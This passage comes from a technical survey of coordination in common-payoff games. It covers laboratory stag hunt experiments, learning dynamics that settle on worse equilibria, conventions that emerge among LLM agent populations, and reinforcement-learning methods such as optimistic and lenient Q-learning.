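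Devetag and Ortmann also argue that experiments are more realistic when participants can talk, repeat the game and watch what others do, so groups outside the laboratory should fail to coordinate less often than the early experiments suggest. This is plausible, but they concede that they can't tell from a survey of laboratory studies how common failure is, since nobody had matched the experimental conditions to those that real groups face.

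Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, asked instead what separates the successes from the failures. They combined the data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments, with 970 participants, and ran new ones. Their main measure is the size of stag's basin of attraction, which is the highest probability that the partner hunts hare at which hunting stag is still worthwhile. This size is one third for the stag hunt in the section on risk dominance. Stag is risk-dominant when its basin is larger than one half.

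In the earlier experiments, the share of people hunting stag in round eight ranged from 0% to 90% across games where stag was not risk-dominant. In the main new experiment, 70 people played 16 different stag hunts on one screen, with a new partner in each of 15 rounds. By the last round, 9% hunted stag in the game where stag had the smallest basin (0.09), and 97% did in the game where it had the largest (0.77). Risk dominance did not cleanly separate the games in which people coordinated on stag from those in which they failed to. In a game where stag was narrowly risk-dominant, with a basin of 0.53, only 40% hunted it. In another, with a basin of 0.57, the share hunting stag rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another.

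People who played only one game also behaved differently. In one of the 16 games, only 20% hunted stag by the end, but the rate rose to a high level among people who played only that game, even though hare was risk-dominant. The researchers added actions to test whether complexity explained the gap, but this made little difference. Paying people in chances to win a fixed prize, a method meant to cancel out attitudes to risk, also made little difference. That counts somewhat against Al-Ubaydli's example of cautious groups, although these players changed partners instead of staying in a lasting group.

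### When everyone is paid the same

Nearly all of this evidence comes from games in which a player who takes the risky action alone bears the loss alone. To see how much that matters, suppose 15 students in the original minimum-effort game pooled their earnings and split them equally. Each would get $0.60 plus $0.20 times the minimum effort, minus $0.10 times the *average* effort. Every matched effort would still be a strict equilibrium, paying $1.30 each at the top and $0.70 at the bottom. But choosing 7 instead of 1 when someone else has chosen 1 would cost a student 4 cents instead of 60. When all the others have chosen 7, choosing 7 instead of 1 would gain the student $1.16 instead of 60 cents. To justify choosing 7 over 1, a student would need only a one-in-thirty chance that everyone else will choose 7, compared with an even chance in the original game.

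The collapse in the 1990 experiments is therefore weak evidence about teams whose members all receive the same payoff. Group size would still matter in such teams, because one low choice lowers the minimum for everyone. The problem in the median game would also remain, because no one can move the group alone, although pooling payoffs would reduce the loss to a person who tries and fails.

Behavior in stag hunts may not predict behavior in games with identical interests. In the stag hunt where only 40% of people hunted stag, players got 90 each if both hunted stag and 60 each if both hunted hare. If they chose differently, the stag hunter got 20 and the hare hunter 45. A player who deviates alone therefore loses 45 from the stag equilibrium and 40 from the hare equilibrium, the same losses as in a Hi-Lo game that pays 45 or 40 for matching and nothing otherwise. If only these losses mattered,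 about 60% of people should end up choosing the 40 in that Hi-Lo game. This seems unlikely, since almost everyone chooses High in ordinary Hi-Lo experiments. People in the stag hunt were probably also responding to the guaranteed payoff from hare, or to the fear of being the only one to lose, neither of which exists in Hi-Lo.

A few experiments pay both players identically and still make the best equilibrium risky, including the number game in the previous section. In that game, 64% of players chose 10, the best and riskiest number, so two randomly chosen players would both have picked it about 41% of the time. Players played only once and had no chance to learn.

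Andreas Blume and colleagues ran another experiment in 1998, which Wang describes. One player, the sender, sees which of two situations holds and sends one of two symbols that have no meaning at the start. The other player, the receiver, then picks an action. The right action for the situation pays both players 7 and the wrong one pays both nothing, but the receiver can also choose a safe action that pays both 4. In the best equilibrium, each symbol stands for one situation. In a worse one, the symbols mean nothing and the receiver always plays safe. Acting on a symbol is worthwhile only if the receiver is more than 57% sure what it means.

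In the first round, 44% of play fitted the best equilibrium and 39% the worse one. These figures were 88% and 5% by round five, and 94% and 5% by round 20. The safe equilibrium is easier to leave than (Low, Low) because senders can start using the symbols consistently without lowering their payoff while the receiver is still playing safe. More feedback also helped players coordinate. In a version without the safe action, 100% of play fitted the best equilibrium by round 20 when players saw the history of all the pairs, compared with 72% when they saw only their own pair's history.

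A harder test would need a group of three or more with a shared payoff and a bad equilibrium that the group can't leave without first lowering that payoff. The pooled version of the minimum-effort game would meet these conditions, but each try would cost only 4 cents. The three-player game from the section on risk dominance would be more demanding, because if the players switch from B to A one at a time, the payoff falls from 9 to 4 and then to 0 before it reaches 10.

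## How learning settles on a worse convention

Players who share a payoff and play the same game repeatedly may not reach the best combination of choices, even though any improvement for one is an improvement for all. Whether they do depends on how they revise their choices, what kinds of mistakes they make and how much time they have.

### One change at a time

A simple learning rule is one-at-a-time best response. At each step, one randomly chosen player switches actions if another would give a higher payoff against what the others are currently doing. Because all players share the same payoff, every switch makes everyone better off. No combination of actions can therefore recur, so in a finite game play must eventually stop. It stops at the first combination that no player can improve by switching alone, which is a Nash equilibrium but not necessarily the best one.

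Suppose two players in Hi-Lo start with different actions. Whoever moves first copies the other, so they end at (High, High) if the player on Low moves first and at (Low, Low) otherwise. If they choose their first actions by coin toss, they reach each equilibrium half the time. This would still be true if High paid a million, because the player who moves is only choosing between a match and a mismatch.

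Learning can even be more likely to reach the worse equilibrium than the better one. In the three-player game from the section on risk dominance, the shared payoff is 10, 0, 4 or 9 when zero, one, two or three players choose B. If exactly one player chooses B, that player would switch to A to get 10, while either of the others would switch to B to get 4. If each player is equally likely to move next, the next move is towards B two times in three. Once two players choose B, the third always follows. If all three choose their first actions by tossing a coin, they end at all-A one time in four and at all-B three times in four.

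Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, note that under this rule players who reach a strict equilibrium stay there, and that one can't predict which strict equilibrium they will reach.

### Learning from past play

In fictitious play, each player uses the frequency of the other's actions over all past rounds to predict the next one, and plays the best reply to that prediction. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that when players have identical interests, these frequencies always approach an equilibrium, though it may be worse than another available one. In *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024) list fictitious play and best response among many rules that reach some equilibrium in potential games. They name only one rule, discussed below,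 that is known to reach the best equilibrium.

Write *Hi* and *Lo* for the two payoffs in Hi-Lo. A player who expects High with probability *p* earns *Hi* × *p* on average from High and *Lo* × (1 − *p*) from Low, so High is better when

*p* > *Lo* / (*Hi* + *Lo*).

With payoffs of 2 for coordinating on High and 1 for coordinating on Low, a player chooses High if they believe the other will do so with probability above one third. If both players start above this threshold, both choose High, see each other do so, and never switch. If both start below it, they stay with Low for the same reason. If one starts above and the other below, they choose different actions, and the outcome depends on whose belief crosses the threshold first.

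Each equilibrium therefore has a basin of attraction, the set of starting beliefs that lead to it. If beliefs change slowly and every pair of starting beliefs is equally likely, Low's basin contains a fraction *Lo*² / [*Hi*(*Hi* + *Lo*)] of those pairs. This fraction is one sixth for payoffs of 2 and 1, less than 1% for 10 and 1, and 43% for 10 and 9.

A big advantage for High thus helps players who start with no history, but it helps much less once they have one. Suppose two players have chosen Low for 100 rounds and one of them now switches to High for good. With payoffs of 2 and 1, the other will not follow until High makes up more than a third of the first player's past choices, which takes 51 rounds. Both players earn nothing in the meantime. The switch would still leave them better off overall if they had more than another 51 rounds to play after that, since they would then get 2 a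 round instead of 1. But players who follow this rule only respond to past play and never choose a move to influence what the other will do later.

Monderer and Shapley's theorem is also about how often players choose each action, not what they earn. The two repair crews from the first section, for example, get 1 if they go to different sites and 0 if they meet. If each starts with a slight expectation that the other will go north, both go south and meet. Each then expects the other to go south, so both go north and meet again, and so on every day. Consistent with the theorem, the frequencies approach one half, which matches the equilibrium in which both crews toss coins. But the crews get 0 every day, while actually tossing coins would separate them half the time.

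Even reaching an equilibrium can take a very long time. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) constructs a two-player game with identical payoffs in which fictitious play must pass through every nonzero entry of the payoff table before it reaches the only equilibrium where neither player randomizes. The number of rounds this takes grows faster than exponentially with the table's size. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) proves similar results for a popular family of learning rules that also use the whole history of play but randomize their actions. These rules can be exponentially slower than mirror descent, a close relative, and the paper links the difference to how readily a rule discards past information.

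### Learners leave coin tosses but not Low

Crews whose beliefs differ even slightly do better than the unlucky pair above. If one crew slightly favours north, south becomes the better choice for the other, which makes north better still for the first. As both crews learn, this difference grows until they go to different sites every day.

This is an instance of a general result. In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) study equilibria in which players randomize, and ask which of them hold up under a broad class of learning rules whose users know only their own payoffs. They prove that if such an equilibrium is stable in a suitable sense, no small joint change would benefit all the players. (The theorem ignores the parts of a player's payoff that depend only on others, which don't affect what the player learns.)

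The mixed equilibrium of Hi-Lo, where each player chooses High with probability one third, fails this test. If the players change these probabilities to *x* and *y*, each player's gain over staying at one third is 3(*x* − ⅓)(*y* − ⅓). The gain is positive if both probabilities rise or both fall, so learners drift away from the mixed equilibrium in one of those directions.

If the players drift towards Low, they end at (Low, Low). The theorem by So and Ma does not apply there because it covers equilibria with randomization, and So and Ma say explicitly that learning near strict equilibria can settle on outcomes that are bad for everyone. Small joint changes do not help the players either, because the expected payoff falls at first when both become slightly more likely to choose High.

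### When every mistake is equally likely

Players who make no mistakes never leave a strict equilibrium, but real players do make mistakes, and engineers sometimes build them in so that agents explore. If each player who revises makes a mistake with a small probability, play never settles permanently, and in the long run it spends some share of its time at each equilibrium. A combination is stochastically stable if its share stays above zero as the probability of a mistake approaches zero. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the idea in 1990. In 1993, Young, and separately Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, turned it into a method for selecting equilibria.

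If all mistakes are equally likely, the method amounts to counting how many are needed to move from one equilibrium to the other. In the three-player game, one mistake at all-A puts one player on B, and best replies can then lead to all-B. One mistake at all-B leaves two players on B, and the third soon switches back. Two mistakes are needed before best replies can lead to all-A. When mistakes are rare, two are far less likely than one, so all-B, the worse equilibrium, is the only stochastically stable one.

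When players revise one at a time and make mistakes in 1% of revisions, they take about 156 revisions on average to move from all-A to all-B and about 15,400 to move back. They spend 96% of their time at all-B and 1% at all-A. This split becomes more lopsided as mistakes become rarer.

When two people play Hi-Lo, a single mistake is enough to leave either equilibrium, and best replies from a mismatch are equally likely to lead to High or Low. The players therefore spend equal time at each, however much better High is. In a large population, the better convention has the advantage. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, everyone plays against everyone else in each round, and people then move towards whichever action earned more on average. With 30 people, it takes 11 mistakes in the same round to move them from Low to High and 20 to move them back. But if each person errs 1% of the time,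 11 or more will err in the same round only about once in 200 trillion rounds.

### When costly mistakes are rarer

In 1993, Lawrence Blume studied a different kind of noise, now known as log-linear learning. One randomly chosen player revises at a time and picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(*u*/*T*), where *u* is the payoff the action would give if the others kept their current actions. *T*, called the temperature, sets the amount of noise. At a very high temperature players choose almost at random, and near zero they almost always choose the best reply. At temperatures in between, the more payoff a mistake would lose, the less often players make it.

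In a common-payoff game, the long-run probability of every combination *a* is then proportional to exp(*u*(*a*)/*T*). To see why, take two combinations that differ in one player's action and whose payoffs differ by *d*. When that player revises, they are exp(*d*/*T*) times as likely to choose the better combination as the worse one. If play is at the better combination exp(*d*/*T*) times as often as at the worse one, moves in the two directions balance and the proportions don't change. As the temperature *T* falls, play spends nearly all its time at the combination with the highest payoff. This learning rule is the only one that Maddux and colleagues name as known to reach the best equilibrium.

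In the three-player game, log-linear learning favors all-A, the opposite of the previous method's result. Leaving all-A takes one mistake, with a payoff loss of 10. Leaving all-B takes two, with losses of 5 and 4, or 9 in total. These totals are the barriers to leaving each equilibrium, and play spends more time at all-A because its barrier is higher. Claims that "noise" selects good or bad equilibria therefore call for caution, because two reasonable kinds of noise select different equilibria in the same game.

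### How long the long run is

Players gain little by moving from 9 to 10, and the move takes time. Jaleel and Shamma (2018), in *Path to Stochastic Stability*, use a standard result that the time to escape over a barrier of height *H* is on the order of exp(*H*/*T*). Lowering the temperature *T* makes the better equilibrium more dominant but also makes the worse one harder to leave.

| Three-player game | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 |
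|---|---|---|
| **Long-run odds, all-A to all-B** | 2.7 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| **Share of time at all-B** | 27% | 12% |
| **Order of time to leave all-B** | *e*⁹ ≈ 8,100 steps | *e*¹⁸ ≈ 66 million steps |
| **Average time from all-B to all-A** | 12,600 steps | 99 million steps |

At one step per second, the average wait is three and a half hours at *T* = 1 and about three years at *T* = 0.5.

If the best equilibrium's payoff exceeds the worse one's by *g*, odds of *R* to 1 in its favor require a temperature of *g*/ln *R*. Leaving the worse equilibrium then takes on the order of *R* to the power *H*/*g* steps, where *H* is the barrier around it. In Hi-Lo, both the barrier around Low and the gain from High are 1, so at 99-to-1 odds the wait is about 99 steps. In the three-player game, the barrier is nine times the gain, so the wait is about 99⁹ steps, or about 29,000 years at a million steps per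 second. Noise is a good remedy when the gain is large and the barrier is low.

Mathematicians have also tried to bound how long learning takes in potential games in general, usually to reach a combination whose expected potential is within a tolerance ε of the highest. Maddux and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones, including Montanari and Saberi's for players linked in a network and Shah and Shin's for interchangeable players.

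| Bound on the time needed | As the tolerance shrinks | As players are added |
|---|---|---|
| **Montanari and Saberi, networks** | exponential in 1/ε | exponential |
| **Shah and Shin, interchangeable players** | exponential in 1/ε | linear |
| **Maddux and colleagues, any potential game** | polynomial in 1/ε | exponential |
| **Maddux and colleagues, interchangeable players** | polynomial in 1/ε | polynomial |

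These results advance the theory, but their guarantees are still extremely weak. For a game with three players, four actions each, payoffs between 0 and 1, a gap of 0.1 between the best and second-best payoffs, and a tolerance of 0.05, the formula of Maddux and colleagues guarantees success after about 10¹⁵² steps. That game has only 64 combinations of actions. Actual play may be much faster, since the bound has to cover the worst case. But the exponential growth with the number of players reflects the difficulty of the problem itself. Finding a combination close to the best is NP-complete in general, so no learning rule can do it quickly in every large game unless all NP problems can be solved quickly.

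Log-linear learning also requires the player who is revising to know the payoff of every available action, given what the others are doing. Jaleel and Shamma compare it with Metropolis learning, which requires less information. The player tries one randomly chosen alternative, adopts it if its payoff is at least as high, and otherwise adopts it with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows. Both rules give each combination of actions the same long-run probability. Where players can get trapped in a group of combinations under both rules, the barrier to leaving it is never higher under Metropolis learning, so having more information does not necessarily get players out of a bad equilibrium sooner.

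Brown and colleagues suppose that one agent can no longer see what one other agent is doing and has to replace the true payoff with an estimate. They prove that log-linear learning can then settle on very poor combinations of actions, even if the hidden agent barely affects the shared payoff, and no matter which sensible estimation method the first agent uses. The problem disappears if every agent loses sight of the same unimportant agent. This is probably because they then all use the same estimate and still have identical interests, whereas a single agent with its own estimate is in effect playing for a slightly different payoff.

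Another approach is to let players experiment more when they are doing badly. In *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025), each player holds a belief about the others, tests it against what they do, and draws a new one at random if it fails. Players also occasionally draw a new belief without a failed test, with a probability that falls as their payoff rises. In the simplest version, this probability is ξ to the power of the payoff, where ξ is a small number. If ξ is 1%, a player in Hi-Lo would experiment one time in 100 at Low and one time in 10,000 at High.

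One new belief is enough to upset an equilibrium. Both players then draw at random until their beliefs fit together again. They may land on either equilibrium, but they leave High much less often than the other. Yang and Wu prove that in the long run, the rule selects the approximate equilibria in which the worst-off player does best. When the players share a payoff, these are the approximate equilibria with the highest payoff. The height of the barrier no longer matters, because the players don't have to climb it. But with many players and many actions, they may have to draw for a long time before their beliefs fit together.

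### Who moves when, and who meets whom

The results so far for log-linear learning all assume that players revise one at a time. *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (Penna, 2018) examines what happens when several revise at once. Each player then replies to the others' previous choices, so the payoff loss assigned to a joint move is the sum of what each mover gives up relative to a best reply to those choices.

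If any subset of the three players may revise at each step, the barriers in the three-player game remain 10 and 9, because players still lose the least in total by leaving all-B one at a time. But if all three always revise together, the barriers become 10 and 15, and learning selects the worse equilibrium. A single player who switches to B by mistake at all-A gives up 10. At the next step that player returns to A while the other two switch to B, and one step later all three are on B. To get from all-B to all-A with the smallest total loss, all three must switch at once. Each gives up 5, because each expects 9 from staying and 4 from switching alone.

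Without noise, simultaneous revision can also prevent players from reaching any equilibrium. Two Hi-Lo players who start with different actions and always revise together will each copy the other and keep swapping actions forever.

Penna gives the example of a potential game in which each player puts a job on one of several machines and wants a lightly loaded one. When any group of players may switch at once, all the jobs on a busy machine can move to the same lightly loaded machine. In some of these games every allocation is stochastically stable, even those that put all the jobs on a single machine. With ten machines and a little noise, the heaviest load can be up to ten times the optimum in the long run. Without noise, it is at most 1.8 times the optimum in the worst ordinary equilibrium. If players revise one at a time, the long-run figure with noise is at most 1.5.

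The outcome also depends on how people meet. In the model of Kandori, Mailath and Rob, where everyone plays everyone else, a population that plays the stag hunt from the section on risk dominance ends up hunting hare. Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo changed one assumption in 1996 by having each person meet only one random partner per round. Miękisz compares the two models in *Equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching of players*.

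With the same stag hunt payoffs, two mistakes are now enough to switch a population of hare hunters to stag. If two people hunt stag by mistake and happen to meet, stag earns 4 on average that round and hare earns 2, so everyone copies them. In a population of ten or more, leaving stag takes at least three mistakes, so rare mistakes favour stag.

Miękisz shows that this good outcome holds only under some conditions. With these payoffs, learning still settles on hare in populations of fewer than five. It also does so in very large populations if people revise one at a time and the mistake rate stays fixed, because lucky meetings then average out and the model behaves like the older one.

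In Hi-Lo, both models lead to High, but at very different speeds. Among the 30 people above, two who play High by mistake would now be enough to convert everyone if they met. With mistakes 1% of the time, the switch to High is triggered about once in 700 rounds instead of once in 200 trillion. A few people can get the others to leave a worse convention if they meet each other and the others can see how well they do.

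### Conventions among language models

Language models aren't designed to follow any of these rules, so it takes experiments to find out how groups of them settle on a convention. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), populations of 24 agents played a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't, so every pair was playing a common-payoff game. Each agent remembered only its last five interactions and wasn't told that it belonged to a population.

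The experiments used three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released by 2024. With every model, the population came to use a single letter. With all but the oldest model, it did so within 15 rounds, where a round has as many interactions as there are agents. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Other settings make agreement harder. When agents interacted on networks in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the typical run had three or fewer conventions left after about 200 rounds, but only a minority of runs reached a single one within 400. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups to agree on a number when no agent cared which. Agreement was unreliable even without saboteurs and became less likely as groups grew, mostly because the agents stalled or ran out of time. Both studies show failures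 to reach any shared choice, whereas the naming game is more informative about which choice a group reaches.

All the letters in the naming game had the same payoff, so each should have become the convention about equally often, but some did so far more often than others. Ashery and colleagues traced the reason in a version with two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. They nearly always repeated their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. By the third interaction, they chose M 56% of the time.

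The imbalance came from how the agents responded to mixed experience. An agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the two letters reversed throughout, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this accumulated until M usually won. Testing single agents before they interacted would not have revealed the imbalance.

Critics objected that the models might only be reproducing naming-game experiments from their training data, and Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). Such recall could well explain why the agents converge at all, but it less naturally explains the biases, which differ from model to model. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues had populations of agents choose between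 the words "her" and "his". Populations of Qwen and Phi settled on "her", and populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although individual agents of all four models had nearly the same initial leaning.

They also found that interaction could reverse a bias. Single Llama agents chose "straight" more often than "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". As populations grew, chance mattered less, and above a certain size the agents settled on the same word in every run that reached agreement. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A small trial may therefore be a poor predictor of what happens in a large deployment.

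Ashery and colleagues tested how hard it is to change an established convention. They let a population of models agree on one of two letters, then added agents that always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to change everyone's choice ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter was in place. In experiments with people, about 25% has been enough. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated the thresholds for large populations of a DeepSeek model. For one pair of words, a committed 3% could change the convention in one direction, while the reverse change took more than 63%.

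If players give best replies, such asymmetries come from payoffs. A committed group can tip a large Hi-Lo population from Low to High once its share exceeds *Lo*/(*Hi* + *Lo*), which is one third for payoffs of 2 and 1. Tipping the population back to Low takes more than two thirds. For the threshold to be 3%, High would have to pay about 32 times as much as Low. The DeepSeek agents behaved as if one word had an advantage about that large, although both words paid the same. All the conventions in these experiments paid equally, so it remains untested whether a bias of this size would keep a population at an option that paid less. Ashery and colleagues suggest unequal payoffs as a next step.

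Groups of agents can also agree when matching earns them nothing. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026, gave up to 1,000 agents two options with meaningless names. One agent at a time saw a list of all the others' current choices and chose again, with no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. If *m* is the first option's lead (its share of the agents minus the other's), the probability of choosing that option closely followed

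*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1] = exp(β*m*) / [exp(β*m*) + exp(−β*m*)].

This is the formula for log-linear learning at temperature 1/β, with the first option paying *m* and the second −*m*. The agents acted as though an option's value depended only on its popularity. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. When β is below 1, no majority lasts. For *N* agents to agree completely in a reasonable time, β has to exceed about ½ ln *N*, or 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

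More capable models generally had a stronger majority force, though for most models it weakened as the group grew. Groups stopped agreeing at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was well above the level needed for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well agree in larger groups.

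A strong tendency to follow the majority solves the problem of miscoordination but can worsen the problem of settling on a worse convention. Agents that only follow the majority would keep to Low as firmly as to High. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that well-behaved agents can settle into "collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". The experiment by De Marzo and colleagues could not show this directly, since neither option was better, but it did show that conformity has limits. When they named the options "yes" and "no", the models favoured "yes" so strongly that they didn't reliably join even a group that had unanimously chosen "no".

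## Why reinforcement learners miss the best joint action

Most of the learners in the previous section either knew the payoff table or could see how the others had played. A reinforcement learner starts with neither kind of information. It tries actions, receives rewards and repeats what has worked. In a team, each reward also depends on partners who are still trying things out, so an agent that receives −30 can't tell whether its own action was bad or its partner was experimenting. Even if each of ten agents experiments in only 5% of rounds, at least one of them is experimenting in about 40% of rounds.

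The basic algorithm is Q-learning. In a game that simply repeats, each agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*a*) of what each of its own actions is worth. After choosing *a* and receiving reward *r*, it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards *r*:

*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + α[*r* − *Q*(*a*)].

An agent's estimate of an action's value is an average of the rewards that followed the action, weighted toward recent ones. Agents often choose actions using the log-linear learning formula, with these estimates in place of known payoffs and a temperature that they lower over time.

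### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced two small common-payoff games that researchers still use as tests, including the climbing game.

| Shared payoff | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

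(A, A) is the best equilibrium and (B, B) is a dominated one. Early in training, both agents choose almost at random, and these are the average rewards for each action against such a partner.

| Average reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |
| **Agent 2** | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 |

Both agents come to prefer C, but (C, C) is not an equilibrium because agent 1 can earn 6 instead of 5 by switching to B. Agent 2 can then earn 7 by switching to B as well. In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, the agents moved to (B, B) in this way and stayed there. An agent that tries A alone from (B, B) gets −30.

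Learners can favour C even when their partner isn't choosing completely at random. Suppose the partner chooses A with probability *p* and otherwise picks B or C with equal probability. Agent 1 then averages 26*p* − 15 from A and 2.5(1 − *p*) from C, so A is better than C only if *p* is above 61%. For agent 2 the threshold is 65%.

Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that could see each other's actions and learned a separate value for all nine combinations. This helped surprisingly little, because to choose an action, such an agent still has to weight the nine values by how often its partner has chosen each action, which produces nearly the same averages. If exploration fades gradually, both kinds of learner end up at some equilibrium, since leaving one usually takes several exploratory moves close together, but this gives no reason to expect the best one.

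### The penalty game

The other game has two best equilibria and a penalty *k* for mixing them up.

| Shared payoff | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 10 | 0 | *k* |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | *k* | 0 | 10 |

Against a random partner, A and C each earn (10 + *k*)/3 on average and B earns ⅔, so B has the higher average whenever *k* is below −8. When *k* is −100, A and C average −30, so B looks far better, and (B, B) is an equilibrium that yields 2 instead of 10.

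These averages influence the outcome but don't determine it. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, ran ordinary Q-learning on the game with *k* = −100 under several temperature schedules. When the temperature started at 5,000 and was multiplied by 0.9 each round, the agents never reached a best equilibrium. With the same starting temperature, they reached one in 97% of trials when the factor was 0.997 and in 73% when it was 0.998. A schedule that works this well is hard to find without knowing the game beforehand.

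### Relative overgeneralization

Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralization. A learner prefers an action that does well on average with an exploring partner over one that is best when the partner chooses the right action. The name comes from work on evolutionary algorithms in which separate populations evolve the parts of a joint solution and each part is evaluated with many different partners.

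Large penalties make the problem worse, but it can occur without them. Wei and Luke (2016) give an example in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, with payoff rows (10, 0, 0), (0, 5, 6) and (0, 6, 7). The three actions average 3.3, 3.7 and 4.3 with a partner that acts at random, so the agents tend towards the equilibrium worth 7 rather than the one worth 10.

Wei and Luke also say that the problem needs at least three actions per agent. This is right for two agents, in the sense that average payoffs can't mislead both of them if each has only two actions. Let (A, A) have payoff *a*, (B, B) a smaller payoff *b*, and the two mismatches payoffs *c* and *d*. B has the higher average payoff for agent 1 only if *a* + *c* < *b* + *d*, and for agent 2 only if *a* + *d* < *b* + *c*. Adding the two inequalities gives *a* < *b*, which contradicts the assumption that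 *b* is smaller. With three agents, two actions are enough, as in the three-player game from the section on risk dominance, where B does better on average against random partners although everyone choosing A is best.

### Remembering only the best reward

If averages mislead, an agent can judge each action by the best reward it has ever produced. Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed such a rule. For a repeated game it amounts to

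*Q*(*a*) ← max[*Q*(*a*), *r*].

In the climbing game, agent 1's estimates rise to 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C, no matter how often the partner's exploration leads to a payoff of −30. The Stackelberg heuristic ranks the actions the same way, because it also values each action by its payoff when the partner gives the best reply.

In the penalty game, the estimates for A and C both reach 10, so the agents could still pick different actions. Lauer and Riedmiller therefore had each agent keep its current choice until another action has a higher estimate. The first time both agents choose A, their estimates for A rise to 10 in the same round, and both adopt A. If they later try (C, C), C only ties with A, so neither switches. Matignon and colleagues report that the method provably finds an optimal policy in any cooperative game without randomness.

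The optimistic rule, under which an action's estimated value never falls, can fail when rewards are random. Suppose (B, B) in the climbing game gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a certain 7. Its average is still 7, so (A, A) is still best. But after ten visits to (B, B), there is a 99.9% chance that the agents have seen a 14 at least once. Each then values B at 14 and A at 11, and no later zero can lower the estimate for B. They choose B from then on and average 7 a round. On a partly random climbing game of this kind, Matignon and colleagues found that the optimistic rule reached (A, A) in 7% of trials, compared with 100% in the original game.

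The same failure occurred in a penalty game for two to five agents, in which the best equilibria always gave a reward of 10 and the worse ones gave 12 or 6 at random. The optimistic agents failed in every trial at every group size, whereas they always succeeded when the worse equilibria gave a fixed reward of 2. The random version was also harder because it raised the average reward at the worse equilibria from 2 to 9. Ordinary Q-learning still succeeded in every trial with two agents, but in only 10% of trials with five.

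Randomness in the environment can mislead optimistic agents in the same way as randomness in the rewards. In a pursuit task where two predators had to corner a prey together, and their moves did not always go as intended, optimistic agents made about 25 captures per trial at the end of training, while agents using a less optimistic method made about 40. The optimistic agents also incurred nearly twice as many penalties for colliding or attacking without support, because their estimates left out these penalties.

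### Degrees of optimism

Later methods sit between the average and the maximum. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, uses the ordinary update with two learning rates, α when the reward is above the estimate and a smaller β when it is below. Against a random partner, agent 1's estimate for A in the climbing game settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

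α(11 − *Q*) = β[(*Q* + 30) + *Q*].

If α is ten times β, this gives 6.7 for A, and similar calculations give 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C, so A now comes first. But the same bias inflates estimates when rewards are random. If the partner always chooses B and (B, B) pays 14 or 0, the estimate for B settles at 12.7, well above its true average of 7 and above anything A can earn.

*Lenient learning* starts out optimistic and becomes less so with experience. The idea is that low rewards early in training mostly reflect partners' clumsiness, while later they are real information. In the version by Wei and Luke, each action has its own temperature *T*, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent chooses that action. The agent always learns from a reward at or above its estimate. It learns from a lower one only with probability

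1 − exp(−1/θ*T*),

where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. With θ = 1, an agent takes in 2% of low rewards at first, 22% after choosing the action 500 times and 95% after 1,000.

Across twelve test games, this method was in the top group more often than any of the six other methods. The best setting of θ depended heavily on the game. Wei and Luke used 10 million for the original climbing game, 1,000 for the partly random version, and 10 for a version in which every combination of actions gave a random reward. An agent facing an unknown task doesn't know how random the task is, so it can't know how long to be lenient.

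Another approach leaves the estimates alone and changes how agents explore. In the method of Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent chooses between actions according to

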